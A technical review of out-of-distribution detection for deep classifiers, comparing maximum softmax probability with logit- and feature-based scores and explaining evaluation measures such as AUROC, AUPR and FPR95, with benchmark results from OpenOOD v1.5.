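# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with deep networks: maximum softmax probability, outlier exposure and Bayesian uncertainty compared

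## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that distinguishes certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, the model may receive a picture of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still classify the picture as one of those lesion types.

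Much of the work on out-of-distribution detection with deep networks builds on *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed a very simple detector and a set of tests for it. Hundreds of papers have followed. Some propose methods that compute a warning signal from an ordinary classifier, sometimes after training it on examples of outliers. Others propose Bayesian methods, which keep many plausible versions of the network and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Comparing the two approaches is hard, partly because papers differ in how they define the task and in what their percentages mean.

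### From logits to an alarm

Take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and show it an apple. The network computes ten raw numbers, one for each class, called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all ten results:

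p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

Suppose the network, given the apple, produces a logit of 5 for frog, 3 for bird and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 148 for frog, 20 for bird and 1 for each of the others, for a total of roughly 176.5. Dividing each exponential by that total gives 84% for frog, 11% for bird and a little over half a percent for each of the others. The ten probabilities always sum to one, and none of them represents an input outside the ten classes.

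A detector adds that missing option. It computes a single number, the detection score, from the input and the classifier, and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 84% here. The detector flags the apple if the threshold is 90% but accepts it as a frog if the threshold is 80%. Many papers flip the sign so that a higher score means a stranger input, which doesn't change how inputs rank by strangeness. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

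In theory, the best possible score for an input is its probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives this score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. No other score catches more outliers at any given rate of false alarms. But a developer usually doesn't know what the outliers will look like, so the numerator is unknown and every practical score is a substitute for this ratio.

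Even a detector that uses the ideal ratio makes mistakes where the two distributions overlap, because an input there could have come from either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that this rules out perfect detection in the most general setting. Its own results are more encouraging, and it suggests that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to be well behaved.

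### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated two questions separately, whether the classifier has mislabelled a test example and whether that example comes from a different distribution. A murky photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" is misclassified but in-distribution. An apple shown to a classifier with no apple class is out-of-distribution (OOD), and any label the classifier gives it is wrong. The top softmax probability often works tolerably well for both tasks, but their ideal scores differ. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score for catching errors is the expected loss of the classifier's prediction. For OOD detection, the ideal score is the density ratio, which does not involve the prediction.

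The third task is to keep classifying inputs correctly under covariate shift, which changes how they look but not their correct labels. Examples include fog, blur, or a drawing in place of a photograph. Researchers usually hope that the classifier will still label a blurry dog as a dog, rather than raise an alarm. Semantic shift, by contrast, brings in classes that were absent from training, like the apple. The third task is called robustness or OOD generalisation, and sharing the term "OOD" with OOD detection causes a good deal of confusion.

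Detectors also confuse the two kinds of shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, added corrupted, restyled and freshly resampled images of known ImageNet classes to the ID test set, so a good detector had to accept them as ID. On the harder outliers, most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC, a ranking measure on which 50% is chance. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Evidently, detectors often respond to changes in an image's appearance even when its class is familiar, which accounts for much of their apparent sensitivity to new classes.

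Several related fields work on close variants of the problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them roughly as follows. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case with a single known class. Anomaly detection allows for unlabelled anomalies in the training data. The fields differ mostly in test protocol, and methods from one are easy to apply in another.

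### No agreed definition

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, state that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. For their own analysis, they count an input as OOD if it is unlikely under the distribution of the data or lies outside its support, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. They do not offer this as the universal definition, but say that nobody can judge a method theoretically without defining OOD.

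Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work, so they proposed one. They call a distribution OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any percentage below 100%, some set of input–label pairs contains more than that percentage of the new distribution's probability but has essentially no probability under the reference distribution. Their example is a picture of a car compared with a dataset of animals, which never contains a car labelled "car".

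This definition covers the easy cases, but it fits poorly with the same benchmark's treatment of covariate shift. If the training distribution contains no drawings, a drawing of a dog labelled "dog" also falls in a region of zero probability, so a strict reading makes it OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues want detectors to accept it.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the broader definition. They trained one classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews written by amateurs, and their outliers included snippets from professional critics, which fall into the same two classes.

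Most image benchmarks now count an input as OOD if its true class is not one of the classes the classifier can predict. This report uses that definition except where an experiment uses a different one.

### The usual datasets, near and far

A handful of image collections recur throughout this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in the ten classes listed above.
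- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10.
- SVHN consists of small colour images of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes.
- Textures contains pictures of surfaces and patterns.
- ImageNet, in its most common form, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a low-resolution subset with 200 of them.

An experiment pairs one dataset as ID with another as OOD, and the choice of pair strongly affects the results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because its images also show single objects, come from the same larger collection, and include some classes that are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gives the example of "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100 and "truck" in CIFAR-10. SVHN and Textures are far-OOD because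 digits and patterns differ from animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level image statistics.

Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect than near-OOD ones, though there are exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and used the top softmax probability as the score, the average AUROC was 80.3% on the near-OOD sets and 77.8% on the far-OOD sets. For ImageNet, the benchmark labels datasets as "near" if existing detectors performed poorly on them, because similarity in meaning is hard to judge against 1,000 varied classes. It would therefore be circular to cite the poor near-OOD results on ImageNet as evidence that semantic closeness makes detection hard.

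Pairing datasets carelessly can also make a detector look much better or worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, since a detector should accept images from known classes. They also dropped two popular resized test sets because resizing had left visible artefacts, which a detector can detect regardless of what the images show.

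### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are in-distribution (ID), a detector that never flags an input is 99% accurate. The standard alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs caught against the share of ID inputs falsely flagged, as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area under it is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input.

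AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one ID and one OOD input, in which the ID input has the higher confidence. Suppose four ID inputs receive top probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs receive 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, which makes 16 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 each score higher than all four OOD inputs, the one at 0.80 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The detector therefore orders 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 81%. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

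AUROC does not depend on which group is called positive or on how many inputs each group contains. Not depending on group size is a weakness when outliers are rare. Suppose each of the four ID inputs above occurs ten times, giving 40 ID inputs and still only four outliers. AUROC stays at 81%, but a threshold loose enough to catch the outlier at 0.70 now also flags ten ID inputs instead of one.

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, falls when ID inputs are added. Recall is the share of outliers caught, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Averaging the precision measured as each outlier is caught gives about 85% in the balanced case and about 60% with ten times as much ID data. So an AUPR figure means little without the share of OOD inputs in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the ratio at one outlier for every five ID inputs.

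AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive, so papers often report two versions, AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's language experiments, with newspaper text as ID and weblogs as OOD, AUPR-In was 88%, but a random detector would have scored 86%. AUROC for the same experiment was 61%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. It is also the measure most likely to mislead, because papers differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when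 the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

The two versions can give very different results. In the example with eight inputs, 95% of four has to mean all four, and both versions give 50%. If the most confident outlier had a confidence of 0.97 instead of 0.90, catching every outlier would require flagging three of the four ID inputs, so the first version would give 75%. The second version would stay at 50%, because accepting every ID input would still mean accepting two of the four outliers.

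It is easy to make this mistake with published figures. For the top softmax probability with CIFAR-10 as ID, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9%, averaged over several OOD sets. Liang and colleagues report 34.7% against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the first is a rate of false alarms and the second is a rate of missed outliers.

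Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers citing one another while switching between the two definitions of FPR95 without saying so. They proposed separate names, FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, but these have not caught on. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, calls outliers the positive class but measures FPR95 with 95% of the ID data correctly classified, which is the convention that treats ID as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does state that ID is positive. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers has to check each paper's definition, and AUROC is the safer figure when a paper doesn't give one.

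None of these measures determines where to set the threshold, and benchmarks tend to obscure this problem because they treat each pair of datasets separately. A threshold chosen to catch 95% of outliers changes with each OOD dataset, but a deployed system has only one threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score by Liang and colleagues, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold fixed so that 5% of ID images raised false alarms. The detector missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of SVHN house numbers, although its AUROC on SVHN was a respectable 89.9%. They recommend setting the threshold on ID data, or on a separate set of outliers not used in the final test, and keeping it the same for every OOD dataset.

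## Why does the top softmax probability work as a detector, and where does it fail?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016. It needs no retraining and no examples of outliers, and it costs almost nothing, because an ordinary classifier already computes it whenever it labels an input. With p_i as the softmax probability of class i, the score is

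MSP = max_i p_i

With three classes, logits of (4, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.94 and logits of (1.5, 1, 0.5) give 0.51, although the classifier picks the first class both times.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the exponential function grows fast, a moderate gap is enough for near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the top class a probability of 99.3%.

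### A poor probability but a useful ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it Gaussian noise. The top probability averaged 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. Yet MSP separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. A detector uses only the order of the scores, so 91% can be suspicious if most real digits score above 99%.

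The other experiments followed the same design with different datasets. The outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 included SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Those for MNIST included notMNIST, a set of characters in printed typefaces. One text classifier learned to sort messages from 15 internet newsgroups, and messages from five other newsgroups served as outliers. Another labelled the part of speech of each word in newspaper text, and its outliers were words from blogs.

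| Training data | Outliers | Average top probability on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 92% | 85% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire words | Weblog words | 93% | 61% |

The average top probability on outliers is a poor guide to how well they can be detected. Noise images averaged 91% and were fairly easy to detect, while held-out newsgroups averaged only 65% and were harder, presumably because the classifier was often unsure about the familiar newsgroups too. Detection was worst for weblogs, whose style is close to the newswire training text. The detection score was 80% for tweets, which differ more from newswire. But similarity to the training data doesn't explain everything, since the score was 95% for 12 held-out subjects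 from a collection of Reuters news stories.

These figures may slightly overstate how well the detector works. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their in-distribution (ID) group once as all test examples and once as only the correctly classified ones. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets are the same size, but ID images make up 49% of the comparison with Gaussian noise for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, which suggests that they left out the misclassified images. Leaving them out makes detection easier, because misclassified images, like out-of-distribution inputs, tend to have low scores.

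The same tendency lets MSP detect errors. It separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The probabilities were again misleading, because the CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged 80% even when its prediction was wrong.

Making the probabilities more accurate doesn't necessarily improve how they rank inputs. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, chosen so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With two classes, this can't change the order of the scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-100 with classifiers that decline to answer when they are least certain. Temperature scaling made their probabilities much more accurate but brought the classifiers no closer to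 the ideal choice of which inputs to decline.

### Why unfamiliar images lower the score

Ordinary training includes no outliers, so it isn't obvious why they should get lower top probabilities. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) traced the effect to the network's last layer.

By that point the network has turned the image into a list of feature values, a vector z. Each class i has its own weight vector w_i, and its logit (ignoring a small constant) is

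z_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. The length of z measures how strongly the image triggers the features, and the angle measures how well their combination matches the class. Training produces features that separate the known classes and discards most other information. An unfamiliar image therefore tends to trigger the features weakly, or in combinations that match no class well.

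Weak features shrink all the logits and the gaps between them in proportion. Halving the logits (4, 1, 0) from the earlier example lowers the MSP from 0.94 to 0.74. An unusual combination of features also lowers the MSP if the weight vectors have similar lengths and point in evenly spread directions. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks come close to this arrangement, though they deviate somewhat when many classes are related, such as breeds of dog.

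One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the last layer matters by fixing that layer in various positions and training the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Although all versions classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, only those with an evenly spread or freely trained last layer detected pictures of clothing as outliers well.

In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had features resembling digits. So when a random pattern gets high confidence, it is at least partly because the pattern resembles a digit.

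### What the classifier never learned

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This rewards wide gaps between the scores of the correct class and the other known classes, but not features that would separate a known class from everything else. If wheels and a boxy body are enough to tell trucks from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, the network can rely on them, and it will then assign a high truck probability to a bus.

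Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the failure comes from this kind of overlap. They trained networks on each of five image datasets, with the other four as outliers. A score computed from the softmax probabilities averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. They then fitted a density model to the training images' final-layer features and scored each input by how far it fell outside the training clusters, which raised the average to 92.6%. The 4.2-point gain reflects two problems with the softmax score. Some outliers lie outside the clusters but still get high confidence, and some ID images get low confidence because they are ambiguous.

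Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.4 points to outliers that land among the training images in the final layer. No score computed from that layer alone can separate two images that the network has mapped to the same point. The split is approximate because it assumes an accurate density model, and any flaw in that model would inflate the 7.4.

Ambiguous in-distribution inputs are a problem for any score built on class probabilities. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should get low confidence, but it is still a handwritten digit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) bases a broader criticism on the difference between an uncertain label and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

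MSP can also miss a change in the data that doesn't confuse the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise speech sounds and added background noise to the test recordings. The error rate rose only from 29.7% to an average of 30.4%, and MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of just 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. In the same paper, an additional module that used the network's internal features and was trained on artificial noise reached 95% and 98%. Such recordings may not need flagging, though, since the classifier handled them about as well as clean ones.

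### Confidence far from the data

A more basic problem arises with inputs extremely far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks using the ReLU activation function become arbitrarily confident on such inputs. The ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

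1. As long as no unit in the network switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so its logits are f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many on–off patterns, and they divide the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there for good.
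3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The lead of the top class k over another class j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j), which grows without limit as α grows.
4. The MSP equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the MSP approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes, the constants a_k and a_j are equal, and the lead grows by 0.2 for each unit of α. At α = 10 the lead is 2 and the MSP is 88%. At α = 50 the lead is 10 and the MSP is 99.995%.

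The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, including those with max or average pooling. It requires that no region has two identical rows in V, because two classes with the same row could stay tied for the lead. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction x, except those in which two classes tie exactly. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing a lead by a constant slows its growth but doesn't stop it.

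Other classifiers can avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near a stored training example. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, such a network assigns nearly equal probability to every class.

The last condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues found related failures in image classifiers. They scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and for every dataset the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

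A separate test started from noise images and searched for small pixel changes that raised the confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC fell from 82.7% on ordinary noise to 3.5% on the altered noise, which means an altered noise image almost always received higher confidence than a real photograph.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the theorem is less relevant to ordinary benchmarks than people often assume. Papers often illustrate overconfidence with two-dimensional plots, where the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point further out. But a photograph of an unfamiliar object isn't just a photograph of a familiar one with larger pixel values, and a network has far more scope to filter features from an image than from two coordinates. Their estimates support this argument, since overlapping features lowered AUROC more than misplaced confidence did. The theorem matters more where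 measurements have no fixed range, and the altered noise is a warning for any system whose inputs an adversary can choose.

### Catching errors and unseen classes together

Someone relying on a classifier usually wants to know whether to trust its answer. Misclassifying a known type of skin lesion can do as much harm as misclassifying a condition the classifier has never encountered. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore built a benchmark for detecting wrong predictions of any kind. A good confidence score must rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, whether an error comes from a hard image, a change in appearance or a new class.

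Their main measure is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. To compute it, they sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and average the error rates among those accepted at each step. If four predictions in this order are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, which average about 15%. Moving the wrong prediction to the end lowers the average to about 6%. Lower is better, and either a more accurate classifier or a better confidence score can reduce AURC.

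Jaeger and colleagues found that simple softmax scores were the best or close to the best on ordinary test data and under every kind of shift except new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection did better mainly when the new classes were very different from the old ones. Numerical rounding sometimes made MSP less accurate. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, so all such inputs get the same score.

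In *Failure detection in medical image classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and similarly found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat a simple softmax score at catching errors. In October 2026, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* described the evidence on failure detection in much the same way.

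A strong baseline can still be unsafe. The 2025 work on selective classifiers also tested them on cancer images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data, and there they made wrong predictions with high confidence.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) helps explain why MSP does better on the combined task than on OOD detection alone. The study tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training recipes. The table gives AUROC for MSP and two alternatives: KNN, which measures an input's distance to the nearest training examples in the network's feature space, and GRAM, which checks for unusual statistics in the intermediate layers.

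| Detector | Correct vs misclassified ID | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

On OOD detection alone, MSP ranked low among the 21, largely because it often confuses outliers with ID images that the classifier got wrong, as the last column shows. An OOD benchmark counts flagging such an image as a mistake, but a user who wants to avoid wrong answers would want it flagged. GRAM does not confuse the two, and for the same reason it is no better than chance at catching the classifier's errors.

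*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the combined task of accepting correctly classified ID images and rejecting everything else. It measured F1, which balances the share of accepted images that were correct against the share of ID images correctly accepted. With near-OOD outliers, no other single score beat MSP, which reached 67.4 on CIFAR-100 and 70.6 on ImageNet, compared with 53.2 and 64.9 for GRAM. With far-OOD outliers, the best alternatives slightly beat MSP, by 58.0 to 57.0 on CIFAR-100 and 79.4 to 79.1 on ImageNet.

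Li and colleagues also tried pairing MSP, to catch errors, with another score, to catch outliers, each with its own threshold. On CIFAR-100 the best pairing raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 for near-OOD and from 57.0 to 59.2 for far-OOD. These gains are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, where a pair can never do worse than MSP alone. In a stricter trial, they set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers and then tested on MNIST digits. MSP alone scored 24.4, a newer OOD score called ReAct 24.9, and the two together 26.0.

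## How much do other scores from the same network improve on it?

Post-hoc scores flag unfamiliar inputs without retraining the network. They use the network's logits or the hundreds or thousands of feature values in its last hidden layer, rather than only the top probability. On the most thorough benchmark, the best of them beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by up to ten points of AUROC on far-OOD inputs, but by less than three on near-OOD inputs. The best score also varies by dataset.

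### Scores from the logits

The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) both give an MSP of 0.94, although the second set may reflect a much stronger match with the known classes. The simplest way to keep the overall level of the logits is to use the largest one as the score, which is 4 for the first set and 14 for the second. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that this maximum logit score beat earlier methods on all its large-scale tasks, including images with several labels and street scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

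Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

−E(x) = T · log(exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

K is the number of classes, T is a temperature, usually 1, and E is called the energy. Familiar inputs should have low energy and therefore a high score. The two sets of logits above give scores of 4.07 and 14.07. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the score always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus T log K. With ten classes and T = 1, the energy and maximum logit scores therefore differ by at most 2.3, and they tend to perform alike.

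At T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the same classifier gives a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, the energy score reduced the share of outliers that this classifier missed from 51.0% to 33.0% across six outlier sets. Yet average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

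Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the training data, but ordinary training gives only a weak reason to expect this. Adding 10 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 10 but leaves the training loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss need not align the score with density. Training does tend to raise the scores of training images, because it pushes up the correct class's logit, which usually contributes most to the score. Extreme inputs are also a problem for energy. If the largest logit keeps growing as an input is scaled up, the energy score grows too, making the input appear more familiar.

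ODIN, the 2017 method by Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax but changes both the logits and the image:

1. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax.
2. Work out how each pixel affects the top probability, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_max(x; T)).
3. Run the network on the altered image x̃, and use the new top probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

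At a large temperature, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so the top probability is roughly (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T). The ranking then depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, whereas MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-largest ones. For example, logits of (10, 8, 0) have an MSP of 0.88, lower than the 0.94 for (4, 1, 0). But their top logit exceeds the average by 4, compared with 2.3 for (4, 1, 0), so ODIN's temperature reverses their order. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers.

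Some newer scores are closely related to this one. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes the average gap between the top logit and the others. In its simplest form, with K classes, this gap is the top logit's lead over the average logit multiplied by K/(K − 1), so it ranks inputs exactly as ODIN's temperature scaling does in the limit of high temperature.

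### Scores from the features

The last hidden layer contains information that the logits lack, because an image can have unusual features and still produce ordinary logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's feature vector h lies from the average feature vector μ_i of each class:

d_i(x) = (h − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_i)

The score is minus the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. For two unrelated features with variances of 1 and 25, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

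The relative Mahalanobis score is minus the smallest value of d_i(x) − d_0(x), where d_0 is a background distance computed in the same way as d_i but from the mean and covariance of all the training images together. An unusually dark photograph of a cat may be far from both the average cat and the average training image, so the subtraction cancels much of the distance.

Both versions assume that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cluster. The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, does not require this. It scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image's vector to the k-th closest training vector. The detector therefore has to store the training features and search them for every input.

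Two other methods, ReAct and ASH, alter the features and then compute an energy score from the resulting logits. ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling c, on the idea that outliers often trigger a few features far too strongly. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. An outlier with features (0.2, 0.8, 6.0) gets a logit of 7.0, while a familiar image with features (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) gets 3.0. With a ceiling of 1, the logits become 2.0 and 2.9, so the familiar image now has the higher logit. ASH instead sets the smallest features, which make up a large share of the total number, to zero and simplifies the rest, for instance by giving them all the same value.

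### OpenOOD v1.5

The papers that introduced these scores are hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) observed that some papers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, and that results on some benchmarks had passed 99%, which left little room for improvement. It introduced a common test with 35 methods.

For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues expanded the test to about 40 methods and four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of it. They used separate outliers for training, choosing settings and final testing, which the original version had not always done. Each result is an average over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, where they mostly used existing networks.

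Two of the test sets come from the same collections as the images used to choose settings. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues chose settings with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes and used the rest of Tiny ImageNet as a test set. For the ImageNet tests, they split OpenImage-O, a collection of varied web photographs, in a similar way. Scores with adjustable settings may therefore have a small advantage on those two test sets.

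The table gives AUROC for the scores described above.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | ImageNet-1K near-OOD | ImageNet-1K far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
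| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours lead on CIFAR-10 but trail MSP by five points on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K. Someone who picked a detector from the CIFAR-10 results alone could easily choose one that does worse than MSP on larger images.

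The gains are also larger on far outliers than on near ones. Of the 18 other post-hoc methods with results on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat MSP on far-OOD inputs but only six did on near-OOD inputs. Across the four ID datasets, the best post-hoc method for each beat MSP by 0.3 to 2.6 points on near-OOD inputs and by 2.8 to 10.5 points on far-OOD inputs. These ranges overstate the gains because the best method was chosen after seeing the test results.

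Temperature scaling is the only post-hoc method that beats MSP on all four datasets, both near and far. With more than two classes, dividing the logits by a constant can change how the inputs rank. The gains range from 0.1 to 2.3 points, and the smallest is well within the variation between training runs.

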